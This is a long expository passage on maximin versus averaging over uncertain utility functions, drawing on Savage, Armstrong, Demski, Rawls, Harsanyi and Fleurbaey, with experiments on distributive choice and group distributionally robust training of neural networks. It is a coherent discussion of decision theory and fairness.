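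Minimising regret gives some information a positive value, as with the ladder. Savage describes a person who is shown three coins, either two pennies and a dime or two dimes and a penny, and must guess whether the odd one out is a penny or a dime. He loses 8 if he guesses wrong and 1 if he looks at a coin first. Without looking, he can do no better than guess at random, for an expected loss of 4. If he looks at a coin chosen at random and guesses the opposite kind, he will be wrong a third of the time, so his expected loss falls to 1 + 8/3, or about 3.7, and under the rule he should look.

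Under minimax regret, relevant information can be worth nothing. The rule gave the crew the plan (8, 4, 0), with regrets of 16, 16 and 12. Suppose a perfect study could show only whether C was right. If it was, the authority could eliminate the regret of 12 by having the crew spend all year on flood defences. But the largest regret would stay at 16, because the study wouldn't help the authority divide the crew's time between wildlife and the harvest. The authority would therefore pay nothing for the study, even if it thought C was 90 per cent likely to be right.

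### Choosing in complete ignorance

Defenders of worst-case rules can answer that all these examples supply probabilities, while the rules are for people who have none. Milnor's axioms are also meant for that setting. One of them requires that the labels on the states make no difference. If we apply it to utility functions, swapping an almost certain function with a nearly impossible one should not affect how the authority chooses, so the axiom rules out any use of likelihood. This is reasonable for an authority that knows nothing about the odds, but it doesn't justify ignoring the odds when the authority knows something about them.

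In this setting, maximin avoids a weakness of the plain average, whose answer can change when a function is duplicated. With equal weights on A, B and C, the average has the crew spend all year on wildlife. If an adviser replaces the flood function with five copies of itself, five of the family's seven functions measure flood safety. A month on flood defences then adds 5/7 of a point to the average and a month on wildlife adds 4/7, so the crew moves to flood defences although nobody has learned anything new.

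This is a good objection to using equal weights to express ignorance. It doesn't apply to an authority that weights functions by how likely they are to be right, because the five copies would share C's original probability. Maximin has a related weakness. Suppose two versions of the flood function give a plan 14 and 6. If the authority treats them as one function with an uncertain detail and gives each version an even chance, the plan scores 10. If it lists them separately, the plan's lowest score is 6.

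Savage also doubts that complete ignorance is a stable position. He argues that a chooser who wants a consistent ranking of acts, and who accepts what he calls the sure-thing principle, has in practice already assigned personal probabilities. The principle says that when two acts have the same result in some case, the size of that result should not affect how they compare. Maximin can violate it. Suppose one plan scores 60 under A and 6 under B, another scores 12 under A and 30 under B, and both score the same under C. If the score under C is 40, maximin prefers the second plan, whose lowest score is 12 rather than 6. If it is 0, maximin is indifferent, because both plans have a lowest score of 0. Savage's argument will not persuade someone who finds this acceptable, and people who favour worst-case rules often reject the principle.

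### Armstrong's case against the minimum

Stuart Armstrong, who works on the problem of giving AI systems the right goals, has made the objection specifically about a minimum over utility functions. He considers a designer who knows which quantities might matter but not which of them really do. Some are valuable in proportion to their amount. Some may be necessary, like the existence of conscious minds, so that nothing else counts if they are lost. And some, like suffering, may be disastrous if they go too far. Each candidate utility function picks out some quantities of each kind and gives the score

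(sum of the valuable quantities) × (1 if every necessary quantity is above zero, otherwise 0) − (sum of e^(−v) over the dangerous quantities v).

An average over the candidate utility functions reflects how likely each quantity is to matter. If n of N possible necessities are real, and all selections are equally likely, losing one of the N multiplies the first part of the average by 1 − n/N. Under the minimum, losing any one eliminates that part. In Armstrong's extreme case, only one of a trillion trillion possible necessities is real. Losing one then reduces the first part of the average by a trillion-trillionth, but eliminates it under the minimum.

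The loss from using the minimum has no upper limit. Suppose one possible necessity has already failed, and the valuable quantities add up to 1,000. Leaving the dangerous quantities aside, the lowest score is 0, because some function counts the failed quantity as necessary. Now consider a plan with one chance in a million of restoring it, at the price of cutting the sum from 1,000 to 0.001. The lowest expected score rises from zero to a billionth, so maximin picks the plan. It would do the same if the sum started at a trillion. (Armstrong takes the minimum outcome by outcome and then the expectation, but in this case the two calculations agree.)

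Armstrong allows that this comparison is a little unfair, because he built the average with some care and then simply took the minimum of the same functions. A designer could first adjust the functions to reflect the known trade-offs, and then take the minimum. But Armstrong argues that this would involve most of the steps needed to build a good average. His general claim, which he says he has not fully proved, is that any good reason for using the minimum is also information that can improve the average. If averaging would cause a problem, the designer should ask how bad it is and how much would be worth giving up to avoid it, and then build the answer into the functions or their weights.

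Suppose the authority in the river example worries that averaging will leave the town with no protection. If C is right and the town's score is below 5, people will die, which the authority considers as bad as losing 1,000 points. It can add that loss to C. Then, even if it is 95 per cent sure of A and gives C 5 per cent, moving five months from wildlife to flood defences loses 19 points on average and gains about 50. An authority that averages will therefore protect the town until its score reaches 5, then give the remaining months to wildlife.

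In *All I know is Goodhart*, Armstrong considers another case, where the only extra information is that maximising a proxy tends to go wrong, which is one version of Goodhart's law. For instance, a factory rewarded for straight pieces of metal will eventually stop making usable nails. Let V be the proxy, U the true utility and W = U − V the error. If errors in either direction are equally likely, they cancel out, and an agent that averages over them maximises V. Armstrong then assumes that the policy that maximises V is worse by U than some default. This rules out many possible errors, and those that remain no longer cancel.

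Suppose the default scores 10 on the proxy with no error, and the proxy-maximising plan scores 50 with an error equally likely to be +60 or −60, so that its average value is 50. Once the agent knows that this plan is truly worse than the default, the error must be −60, and the plan is worth −10. A comment under Armstrong's post points out that this may achieve little. If another plan scores 45 on the proxy and its error is unrelated to the first plan's, its average value is still 45, and the agent will choose it instead. A designer can build a worry into an average only as well as they can describe it, and someone who prefers to optimise for the minimum may be worried about things they can't describe.

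### Demski's doubts about averaging

In *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?* (2019), the alignment researcher Abram Demski had already questioned Armstrong's broader claim that averaging over utility functions deals with Goodhart's law. He suspects that a mixture of functions that are each somewhat wrong is also somewhat wrong, and will fail in much the same way when an agent pursues it hard enough.

Demski also points out that a function's weight sets the rate at which an agent that averages the functions trades it against the others, but doesn't reserve a share of the resources for it. If an agent is equally unsure whether its goal is paperclips or staples, averaging gives it no reason to make some of each. It may turn everything into whichever takes fewer resources to make. Demski's first estimate is that the true function needs a weight above one half to guarantee it any consideration.

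That figure depends on the functions having similar ranges. The threshold is higher for the crew because a month's work adds more points on some functions than on others. If only A and C are possible, and the authority is 79 per cent sure that C is right, a month on wildlife still adds 0.84 points on average, while a month on flood defences adds 0.79. An authority that averages would therefore spend the whole year on wildlife and leave the town at 0, though the town's safety is very probably the goal. Maximin would never do this. So averaging can also neglect a function the chooser believes in, even the most likely one in the family.

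A commenter under Demski's post, in line with Armstrong's position, argues that the one-half figure holds only if the true function is roughly linear in resources. If its score drops steeply when something important is lost, as with the 1,000 points for the town, maximising the average will protect that thing. Demski agrees that extra assumptions are needed, but would rather base them on how the agent learned the functions. Candidates that all fit the same evidence about what people want should overlap a lot, which makes it hard to satisfy most of them while doing very badly on one.

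Demski's other main doubt is whether the true function is in the family at all. Many of the guarantees for averaging assume that it is, and he thinks the world and human preferences are too complicated for that. Taking the minimum doesn't solve this problem, because its guarantee covers only the functions in the family, and the crew will sacrifice anything that none of them measures. A larger family is less likely to leave something out, but more likely to include an implausible function that determines the choice.

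### When an opponent picks the function

Some uncertainty comes from an opponent who wants the chooser to fail. A reply to Armstrong's argument describes a driver who must cross a minefield. He knows how many mines there are and that each might not go off, but not where the opponent put them. If he could predict their positions even roughly, he could use probabilities to choose a route. Otherwise, he has to work out the worst thing the opponent could do.

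Suppose a driver must choose between two roads, one of which has a mine on it. He loses 10 if he hits the mine on the left road and 30 if he hits it on the right, which runs along a cliff. If he is 90 per cent sure that the mine is on the left, he takes the right road, because his expected loss there is 3 rather than 9. An opponent who can anticipate this reasoning puts the mine on the right, and the driver loses 30. If the driver instead takes the left road with probability 3/4, his expected loss is 7.5 wherever the mine is, and anticipating his reasoning doesn't help the opponent.

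This is maximin over expected scores, with one function for each position of the mine. Armstrong's version instead takes the minimum for each outcome, which treats every road as mined. Randomising then achieves nothing, and the driver should always take the left road, for a loss of 10.

Armstrong's principle can account for part of this case. A driver who models the opponent will conclude that the mine is on the left with probability 3/4, since the opponent does best by making the driver's choice as hard as possible. With that probability, a driver who averages expects to lose 7.5 on either road and so has no reason to randomise, but must do so to be safe from an opponent who can predict the driver's choice. Demski similarly says that adversarial cases seem to call for randomised strategies, which the simple case for averaging leaves out.

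How far this helps maximin depends on whether anyone is picking the function in order to exploit the chooser. An interest group might do so if it can anticipate the authority's plan and then decide which goal to press for. Ordinary uncertainty about whether wildlife or flood safety matters more is different, because no opponent is making the true goal whichever one the crew has spent the least time on. Savage makes the corresponding point about nature, and regards talk of a malevolent nature as a misunderstanding that comes from treating every decision as a game.

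### Rawls's three conditions

The philosopher John Rawls, whose *A Theory of Justice* Harsanyi was reviewing, does not recommend maximin for choices in general. He thinks that it suits situations with three features:

1. The chooser has good reason to distrust any estimate of the probabilities.
2. The chooser cares very little about gains above the level that maximin guarantees.
3. The other options could lead to results that the chooser could hardly accept.

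Harsanyi's traveller meets the third condition, because the flight could kill him, but he does not meet the others. He knows that crashes are rare, and he cares a great deal about getting a better job than the one maximin guarantees.

Harsanyi accepts that maximin can give reasonable answers, but only in cases where maximising expected utility would do as well or nearly as well. The crew's plan supports this claim. Suppose a score of 10 is enough under every function, so that points above 10 have no value. The plan (0, 2, 10) is the only one that gives every function at least 10. An averager will therefore choose it too, as long as they give each function some probability of being right. The same holds whenever gains above the guaranteed level have no value and every other plan falls below that level under at least one function.

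Rawls could reply that the averager's answer here is the same at any odds, so the authority can reach it without estimating them, which is useful if it doesn't trust its estimates. The agreement is weaker when his conditions are only partly met. If points above 10 were worth a tenth as much as points below, moving a month from flood defences to wildlife would be better on average once P(A) exceeded 2.5 times P(C). An authority with no idea of the odds could still keep the maximin plan, but one that was fairly sure of A would need another reason to keep it.

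Savage's own qualified defence of minimax regret relies on similar conditions. Suppose a friend urges him to take some other act, based on long experience or a tip from a broker. Savage imagines replying that he respects the friend's information, but that he can lose only a small amount with his own choice and could lose many times as much with the friend's. He might say this even if his own probabilities favoured the friend's act, because those probabilities are often vague, whereas he knows the limit on his loss. He thinks such cases are common because observations are often cheap, so a statistician can take a large enough sample to reduce the largest possible regret to an amount nobody minds.

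This defence is harder to use when the uncertainty is about utility functions. A person can take more measurements of a ladder or a coin, and can learn more about what people want by asking them more questions. But it isn't clear what the authority could sample to find out whether wildlife matters more than crops.

### Keeping only the functions one takes seriously

One way to defend maximin against the bog and the one-in-a-million moral view is to exclude them from the family of utility functions. The chooser then uses likelihood to decide which functions to take seriously, and applies the rule only to those.

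Gilboa and Schmeidler's theorem gives a precedent for this. Their chooser takes the minimum expected utility over a set of probability distributions that comes from the chooser's own preferences, rather than over every possible distribution. As long as the chooser prefers some options to others, those preferences determine the set uniquely. A person who is confident about the odds has a small set and comes close to maximising expected utility, and does so exactly if the set contains a single distribution. On this reading, extreme pessimism comes from having too large a set.

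The chooser has to decide how likely a utility function must be to count. If the authority admits every function with at least a 1 per cent chance of being right, a function with a 1.01 per cent chance can control the whole budget, while one with a 0.99 per cent chance has no influence. This moves Harsanyi's discontinuity from zero to 1 per cent. The cutoff could also exclude fifty functions with a 0.9 per cent chance each, which would together have a 45 per cent chance of including the right one. Savage similarly objects to a proposal to disregard small losses of utility, because what counts as small enough would be a personal and ill-defined choice.

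The original objection still applies to the functions that pass the test. If A has a 90 per cent chance of being right and B and C have 5 per cent each, all three pass, and the crew still spends no time on wildlife. Excluding implausible functions limits how strange the rule's choices can be, but the rule still treats a function with a 90 per cent chance the same as one with a 5 per cent chance.

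## When the utility functions belong to different people

Suppose that function A describes what the valley's conservationists want, B what its farmers want and C what the townspeople want. The authority now has three groups of people, each with a real claim on the crew's time, rather than three guesses about one unknown goal. It could discount a guess because it was unlikely, but it can't discount the townspeople for that reason, since nobody doubts that they want to be safe from floods.

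When the functions belong to different people, the objection that maximin ignores likelihood no longer applies, but any loss on a function is a loss to someone. Compared with a year's work on wildlife alone, the conservationists lose 48 points under the plan (0, 2, 10), while the farmers gain 4 and the townspeople gain 10. The conservationists still have 12 points, more than anyone else, so maximin gives no weight to their loss. Applied to people, the rule gives absolute priority to whoever is worst off.

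Maximin also ignores how many people are in each group, so it gives the same plan for a town of ten thousand people as for a single house. A month's work on wildlife adds 4 points for each conservationist, while a month's work on flood defences adds 1 point for each townsperson. Maximising the sum of everyone's scores would therefore favour flood defences once there were more than four townspeople for every conservationist.

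### The difference principle

The best-known version of this priority is the difference principle, from John Rawls's *A Theory of Justice* (1971). Rawls imagines people choosing the principles of their society from behind a "veil of ignorance", knowing general facts about the world but not what their own wealth, talents or social position will be. *Some Ordinalist-Utilitarian Notes on Rawls's Theory of Justice* (Arrow, 1973) summarises the two principles Rawls thinks they would agree on. The first puts liberty before all other goods, so no gain in income can make up for a loss of it. The second, the difference principle, allows inequalities in the other goods only if they improve the position of the least well off.

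The principle doesn't demand equality. Suppose a society has two groups of equal size and can choose between three arrangements.

| Arrangement | Better-off group | Worse-off group | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Some inequality | 40 | 25 | 32.5 |
| Large inequality | 80 | 22 | 51 |

The difference principle selects the second arrangement. The worse-off group does better there than under equal shares, perhaps because higher pay encourages people to train for difficult jobs. The third arrangement has the highest average but leaves the worse-off group with 3 points less. When two arrangements tie for the worst off, Rawls favours leximin.

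Harsanyi had used a similar thought experiment before Rawls and reached a different conclusion. His chooser has an equal chance of becoming any of the n members of society and maximises expected utility, which is

(1/n) × (u_1 + u_2 + … + u_n).

This is the average, so the chooser picks the third arrangement. Harsanyi says that someone who uses maximin behind the veil acts as if they were certain, or nearly certain, of ending up worst off, and he sees no rational basis for that belief.

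Rawls chose maximin partly because he distrusts probabilities. Arrow finds a second reason in Rawls's book, that it is reasonable to be very cautious when a whole life is at stake. But Arrow points out that the utilities in Harsanyi's calculation already reflect people's dislike of risk. If people dread poverty, the difference between 22 and 25 will count for a lot.

In *Some Reasons for the Maximin Criterion*, Rawls (1974) distinguishes his maximin principle, a standard of fairness, from the maximin rule for uncertain choices. He calls them "two very different things" and gives reasons for the first that don't depend on the second. Someone could therefore take Harsanyi's flight to Chicago and still believe that the worst-off members of society have the first claim on its resources.

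### Costly treatment and scarce teaching

Arrow raises a different objection, about resources. He imagines medical procedures that keep people barely alive, with little satisfaction, and that cost so much that the rest of the population falls into poverty. Maximin would apparently require society to adopt them. Suppose 1,000 people have a score of 50 and one patient has a score of 5. A treatment raises the patient to 6 and lowers everyone else to 7. Maximin favours the treatment because the lowest score rises by 1 point, although the total falls by almost 43,000. It would rule out the treatment only if the others fell below 5.

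In one of Harsanyi's cases, a doctor has only enough antibiotic to treat one of two patients with pneumonia. With the drug, the otherwise healthy patient would recover fully, and the one with terminal cancer would live a few months longer. Harsanyi says that under the difference principle the doctor should treat the cancer patient, who is worse off, whereas by common sense the doctor should treat the patient the drug would help more.

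In another case, a society has met everyone's material needs and has some resources left over that it can't divide. They could pay for advanced teaching for an exceptionally gifted mathematician who longs for it, or for training that would help a person with a severe intellectual disability a little, perhaps by teaching him to tie his shoelaces. Harsanyi then imagines a new treatment that would improve one disabled person's condition very slightly, but that society could pay for only by denying many gifted people a higher education. The difference principle requires the treatment no matter how many people lose their education.

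These cases have the same structure as the damaged peat bog, which had the lowest score and barely responded to effort. The authority could suspect that an adviser had put the bog's zero in the wrong place, or that the function didn't matter. A patient's claim is harder to dismiss in this way.

The antibiotic case also depends on how one scores a life. If the score is the number of years left to live, whoever goes without the drug scores roughly 0. Maximin then ranks the two choices equally, and leximin favours treating the patient who can recover. Harsanyi's conclusion requires a measure under which the cancer patient is worse off than the other if neither gets the drug. Suppose that, without the drug, the cancer patient's life as a whole would score 25 and the other patient's 30. The drug would add half a point to the cancer patient's score or 40 points to the other's. Treating the cancer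 patient raises the lowest score to 25.5, while treating the other leaves it at 25, so maximin requires treating the cancer patient.

Harsanyi raises a related problem about saving for future generations. Technical progress will probably make later generations richer, so the present generation is the worst off and, under the difference principle, should save nothing for its successors. Rawls recognised this and, for this question only, assumed that people behind the veil care about their descendants. Harsanyi considers this an ad hoc repair. He admits that adding up utilities can lead to the opposite extreme, because under Frank Ramsey's 1928 method a society can be required to save more than half its national income. He thinks more realistic estimates of how much richer generations gain from extra wealth would lower that figure to a reasonable level.

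### Rawls's replies

Rawls accepts some of these consequences. He argues, following Kant, that we should treat people as ends and never merely as means, and that we fail to do so if we set aside one person's interests because someone else would gain more. Harsanyi objects that a patient who doesn't get a scarce drug has not been used for anyone's benefit. He adds that if refusing someone a resource did treat them merely as a means, refusing the drug to the other patient would be a greater wrong than refusing it to the cancer patient, because the other patient has more to lose.

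In his 1974 paper, Rawls also limits the principle to the basic institutions of a society. It is not meant for a doctor deciding how to treat patients or a university deciding how to treat students. He calls maximin "a macro not a micro principle", a line that Harsanyi quotes. Harsanyi replies that the same cases arise on a large scale. A country has to decide whether its scarce doctors should give priority to the patients they can help most or to the most hopelessly ill, and this can affect several hundred thousand people. He also asks at what number of people the principles of morality are supposed to change, and why.

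Harsanyi's reply works well against a limit based on the number of people, but less well against one based on the type of decision, since someone could argue that a tax system needs a different principle from a hospital ward. However, a law that sets priorities for a national health service looks like part of a society's institutions, so the second limit doesn't clearly exclude Arrow's case.

Rawls also keeps medical costs from using up society's resources by comparing people's shares of goods that everyone needs, such as income, wealth and opportunity, rather than how satisfied they are. On this measure, a rich person with an incurable disease is not among the worst off, so the principle doesn't direct resources to treating them. But the measure also treats two people with the same income as equally well off even if one of them has to spend half of it on medicine.

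It also avoids comparing one person's satisfaction with another's, which raises the same difficulty as setting a common zero and unit for the river functions. Harsanyi thinks we can make such comparisons by imagining ourselves in another person's circumstances with that person's tastes. In his view, these judgments can be right or wrong because the same psychological laws govern everyone. Rawls criticises a different method, which treats everyone's highest possible utility as equal and everyone's lowest as equal. This is range normalisation applied to people, and Harsanyi agrees that it would require arbitrary moral assumptions. He also grants that maximin needs less detailed comparisons than a sum does, and he therefore accepts it as a useful approximation in studies of income tax.

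Rawls's last reply is that the costly cases won't occur in practice, because people's gains are linked. When the better-off do better, he expects the worst-off to do better too, since higher rewards pay for training and encourage good work. He calls this close-knittedness. There was a simple version of it in the river example, when the banks that protected the town also protected the farmers' fields.

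Arrow answers that the claim that everyone's gains rise together seems clearly false. It is easy to think of changes that help the rich and hurt the poor, such as cutting both income tax for high earners and welfare payments. Rawls would say that his principles also demand equal opportunity, which makes such conflicts rarer. But Arrow expects that family background, biology and luck would still create inequalities, and therefore conflicts of interest. He adds that if everyone's gains did rise together, maximin and maximising the sum of utilities would recommend the same policies. The difference principle would then avoid the problem in Arrow's medical example only because it no longer disagreed with utilitarianism in practice.

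### Many small gains against one grave loss

Adding up people's scores also leads to hard cases. Suppose a project would lower one person's score by 40 points and raise everyone else's by a thousandth of a point. The project raises the total once it has more than 40,000 beneficiaries. Opponents of aggregation, the practice of adding up gains and losses across people, think no number of beneficiaries could justify the project. They argue that no beneficiary would have much to complain about if it didn't go ahead, whereas the person it harms would lose a great deal.

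*The tyranny of non-aggregation versus the tyranny of aggregation in social choices* (Fleurbaey and Tungodden, 2010) shows how hard it is to find a rule that stops the worst off from blocking large benefits to many people, and also stops many people from imposing a grave loss on the worst off for tiny benefits. One condition it considers is that tiny gains to well-off people, however many there are, can't justify a much larger sacrifice by the worst off. Another, called replication invariance, is that copying the whole population, with everyone's gains and losses, doesn't change which option is better. Anyone who accepts both conditions must accept maximin, even when a tiny gain to the worst off imposes a substantial sacrifice on any number of better-off people.

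A simplified argument, with somewhat different assumptions from theirs, shows where the conflict comes from. Take one person whose score is 10 and several million people whose scores are 50. Suppose we make two judgements, and suppose that people whom a change doesn't affect make no difference to whether it is good:

1. The worst-off person should give up 0.01 points if this brings 1 point to each of 100 better-off people.
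2. Sharing a gain equally among people who are equally well off is at least as good as giving it all to a few of them.

Applying the first judgement 500 times, with a new group of 100 people each time, lowers the worst-off person from 10 to 5 and raises 50,000 people from 50 to 51. By the second judgement, it would be at least as good to spread those 50,000 points over 5 million people, so that the worst-off person still loses half of what she had but each of the 5 million rises only from 50 to 50.01.

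Replacing 100 with a larger number doesn't help, because the same steps lead to the same kind of result. To avoid that result, we have to reject the first judgement at some level between 10 and 5, for groups of every size. At that level, a hundredth of a point for the worst-off person outweighs a whole point for each of the others, however many there are. Fleurbaey and Tungodden call the two unwelcome results the tyranny of aggregation and the tyranny of non-aggregation, and they consider the choice between them a real dilemma.

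Giving the worst off extra weight, without making their priority absolute, doesn't avoid the first tyranny. Suppose we add up the square roots of people's scores, so that a point matters more to someone who has little. A person who falls from 100 to 25 then loses 5 units. Someone who rises from 10,000 to 10,001 gains about 0.005 units, so just over 1,000 such people outweigh the loss. A plain sum would need only 76 of them, so the extra weight raises the number required, but a large enough group can still outweigh the loss. *On the possibility of non-aggregative priority for the worst off* (Fleurbaey, Tungodden and Vallentyne) explores whether a theory could give the worst off some priority, short of absolute priority, without aggregation.

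One could also give up replication invariance and let the right trade-off depend on population size. This would avoid Fleurbaey and Tungodden's result, but it raises the question of why the number of people should change the principle. Harsanyi put a version of this question to Rawls.

### What people choose

Ordinary moral opinion doesn't settle the dilemma. *The tyranny puzzle in welfare economics* (Cowell, Fleurbaey and Tungodden, 2010) reports a questionnaire in which most participants objected to both tyrannies. The two objections are compatible in principle, but holding both may mean giving up another standard principle of welfare economics.

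Norman Frohlich, Joe Oppenheimer and Cheryl Eavey tested the difference principle more directly in experiments published in 1987. Small groups of students discussed how to distribute income before they knew which income each would receive. The principles they could choose from included the highest income for the worst off (the difference principle), the highest average, and the highest average subject to a guaranteed minimum. The groups had to agree unanimously, and the experimenters then assigned incomes at random and paid the students accordingly. Most groups chose the highest average with a guaranteed minimum, and very few chose the difference principle.

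In *How to Be Helpful to Multiple People at Once*, Gates, Griffiths and Dragan (2020) found more support for maximin. They recruited 173 people in the United States online and asked them to choose one drink that a hotel manager would serve to two guests. Each participant made 20 such choices, after seeing how much each guest would enjoy each of four drinks. In one example, the scores were as follows.

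| Drink | Guests' scores | Total | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 3 and 4 | 7 | 3 |
| Second | 5 and 8 | 13 | 5 |
| Third | 4 and 11 | 15 | 4 |
| Fourth | 2 and 12 | 14 | 2 |

The first drink has the most equal scores, the second is best under maximin, the third has the highest total, and the fourth gives one guest the highest score. Gates and colleagues measured, in standard deviations, how much better the participants' choices did than random ones on each criterion.

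| Who serves, and whom | Maximin | Highest total | Most equal scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| A human manager serves two guests | 19.7 | 11.2 | 10.9 |
| A robot serves two guests | 16.7 | 10.7 | 8.6 |
| A robot serves two friends | 19.0 | 13.6 | 9.7 |
| A robot serves two strangers | 14.7 | 9.5 | 7.3 |
| A manager serves the participant and another guest | 7.8 | 8.7 | about 0 |

In the last condition, the participants didn't know which of the two guests they were, as behind Rawls's veil, and the highest total did slightly better than maximin. These figures compare the criteria indirectly, since a drink that is good by one criterion is often good by another, so Gates and colleagues also fitted a model that estimates how much weight people put on each. When they pooled the participants in each condition, maximin received all the weight in the first four conditions and 0.52 in the last, where the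 highest total received 0.48.

Other participants chose two or three drinks in a row for the same guests. Their choices fitted maximin much better when Gates and colleagues added up what each guest received than when they looked at each drink separately. The maximin figures for the totals were 19.2 with two drinks and 26.1 with three, compared with between 5 and 12 for the separate drinks. So people would serve a drink that one guest disliked if another drink made up for it. Maximin over expected scores also allows this kind of compensation.

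Two differences between the experiments could explain their different results. The students were choosing for themselves and stood to receive the income, whereas most of Gates and colleagues' participants were choosing for other people. In the last condition of the drink experiment, where one of the drinks was theirs, participants paid more attention to the total, which suggests that this difference matters. The groups also differed in size. Maximin neglects at most one person when there are only two guests, but it can neglect nearly everyone in a society with several income classes.

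The choices offered also differed. Gates and colleagues didn't test a rule with a guaranteed minimum, which can lead to the same choice as either maximin or maximising the total. A participant who wanted the highest total, provided each guest scored at least 5, would pick the second drink, as under maximin. With a minimum of 4, the participant would pick the third drink, which has the highest total.

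The stakes in the drink experiment were also low. Every score was positive, and the two guests' scores never added up to more than 16. In the example, choosing the second drink lowers the total from 15 to 13 and raises the lower score by 1. Gates and colleagues acknowledge that maximin and the highest total led to similar choices in their experiments, and Harsanyi also finds maximin reasonable when the two rules mostly agree. The participants never had to decide whether to impose large losses on many people for a small gain to one.

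## Measurements from machine learning systems trained on their worst objective

Engineers train a machine learning model by adjusting its parameters to lower a loss, a number that is higher when the model does worse. If the training data come in groups, such as photographs from several places, the model has an average loss on each group. The negative of each group's loss works like one of the river authority's functions, and the maximin choice is the model whose highest group loss is as low as possible. Researchers can train one model for its worst group and another for the average, then test both on new data to measure how much the worst group gains and the others lose.

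Nobody can solve for the best model directly, as we could for the crew's plan. The usual procedure keeps a weight on each group, raises the weights of groups on which the model does badly, and trains the model on the weighted sum of the losses. If q_g is the weight on group g and L_g is its current loss, each round sets

new q_g = q_g · exp(η·L_g) / (sum of the same product over all groups),

where the number η controls how fast the weights move. The model then takes a small step that lowers the sum of q_g·L_g. This is the multiplicative-weights method.

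### Two rounds with the river authority

The authority could plan the crew's year in the same way. In each round, it drafts the 12-month plan with the highest weighted score. It then halves each function's weight for every 30 points the function scores under the draft, and rescales the weights to add up to 1.

| Round | Weights on A, B, C | Months on A, B, C | Scores | Weights multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
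| 1 | 0.333, 0.333, 0.333 | 12, 0, 0 | 60, 6, 0 | 0.25, 0.87, 1 |
| 2 | 0.118, 0.411, 0.471 | 0, 12, 0 | 12, 30, 0 | 0.76, 0.5, 1 |

With equal weights, the first draft puts the whole year into wildlife, which has the highest return. Wildlife scores 60 points, which cuts its weight to a quarter, while flood safety scores 0 and keeps all of its weight. After rescaling, a month adds 0.47 to the weighted score if spent on wildlife, 0.82 on the harvest and 0.47 on flood defences, so the second draft puts the whole year into the harvest. That halves the harvest's weight, and the rescaled weights become 0.117 for wildlife, 0.268 for the harvest and 0.615 for flood safety. A month on flood defences now adds the most, so the third draft puts the whole year there.

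Each draft neglects two of the functions, but averaging the drafts corrects this. If the authority changes the weights slowly and runs many rounds, the average plan approaches the maximin plan, (0, 2, 10), and the average weights approach the weights implied by that plan. The theory behind this requires convex losses. Neural network losses are not convex, so experiments have to show whether the method works for them.

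### Group distributionally robust optimisation

The standard early experiments are by Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. They call the approach group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO. They used three datasets in which a misleading clue usually gives the right answer:

- Waterbirds has 4,795 training pictures of birds pasted onto backgrounds. Waterbirds usually appear over water, and only 56 pictures show one on land.
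- CelebA has 162,770 photographs of celebrities, and the task is to tell whether their hair is blond or dark. Only 1,387 show blond men.
- MultiNLI has 206,175 pairs of sentences, and the task is to tell whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. Words like "never" usually go with a contradiction, and in only 1,521 pairs does the second sentence follow even though such a word is present.

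A model that relies on the clue can have high average accuracy and still get most examples from a rare group wrong. The table gives the percentage of test examples that each model got right after Sagawa and colleagues tuned both methods.

| Dataset | Average, ordinary training | Average, group DRO | Worst group, ordinary training | Worst group, group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 97.0 | 93.5 | 63.7 | 91.4 |
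| CelebA | 94.9 | 92.9 | 47.8 | 88.9 |
| MultiNLI | 82.8 | 81.4 | 66.4 | 77.7 |

The worst groups gained between 11 and 41 points, and the averages fell by between 1 and 4. The averages fell because the rare groups are so small that a small loss on the common groups outweighs their gains. Waterbirds on land make up about 1 per cent of the training pictures, so in a test set with the same proportions, a gain of 28 points on them would add only about 0.3 points to the average.

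These gains depended on regularisation, or limiting how closely a model can fit its training data. Without strong limits, both kinds of model classified nearly every training example correctly, including those in the rare groups. All the training losses were then close to zero, so group DRO had no badly served group to favour. On new photographs from CelebA, both models classified only 41.1 per cent of the worst group correctly.

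Sagawa and colleagues then penalised large parameter values heavily, so that no model could fit everything. Ordinary training then fitted the rare group poorly, getting only 40.4 per cent of CelebA's worst training group right, compared with 93.4 per cent for group DRO. On new photographs, the figures were 37.8 and 86.7 per cent. Stopping the training early had a similar effect. Regularisation limits how much the model can fit, just as the crew had only 12 months, and the two rules differ only when the limit is too tight to satisfy every group.

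Small groups also tend to do worse on new data than their training loss suggests. To allow for this, Sagawa and colleagues added a constant to each group's loss, larger for smaller groups, which is equivalent to shifting each function's zero. On Waterbirds, this raised the worst group's accuracy from 84.6 to 90.5 per cent and lowered average accuracy from 96.6 to 93.7 per cent. When the constants were too large, the small groups improved further but the large ones did worse.

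A simpler method is to fix the weights in advance so that every group counts equally. This worked almost as well on the two image datasets, but on MultiNLI the worst group's accuracy was 64.8 per cent, lower than with ordinary training. Sagawa and colleagues also prove that when losses are not convex, there may be no fixed weights that produce the maximin model. The experiments used ResNet-50, an image model, and BERT, a language model, both very small by current standards.

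### Mathematics problems sorted by difficulty

*Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (Panaganti, Liang and colleagues, 2026) applied the method to language models that learn mathematics by attempting problems and receiving a reward for correct answers. The training program groups problems by difficulty, measured by how often at least one of eight answers is correct. Problems move between groups as the model improves, so the objectives change during training.

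Panaganti and colleagues trained three sizes of the Qwen3 model, all small compared with leading systems. The table gives the percentage of test problems for which at least one of eight answers was correct.

| Model size | Ordinary training | Extra weight on bins with a high loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion parameters | 50.7 | 55.7 |
| 4 billion | 56.3 | 63.7 |
| 8 billion | 62.0 | 67.6 |

In a separate test on the MATH benchmark, a new version of group DRO raised the share of correct first answers in the worst group from 33.9 to 39.6 per cent. An earlier version reached 37.7 per cent, but its weights concentrated on about 12 groups. The new version spread them over about 24 by averaging each group's loss over time and preventing common groups from dominating.

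The average rose here instead of falling. Panaganti and colleagues argue that a model learns very little from practising problems it has nearly solved, so moving effort away from them loses little. The crew, by contrast, had constant returns. The benchmark figures come from the best point in each training run, so they may overstate how well all the methods perform.

The reward system also gives this method some protection against problems the model cannot solve. It compares the rewards for several answers to the same problem. If all the answers are wrong, the comparison gives a signal of zero, so multiplying it by a larger weight has no effect.

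### When the worst group is only noisy

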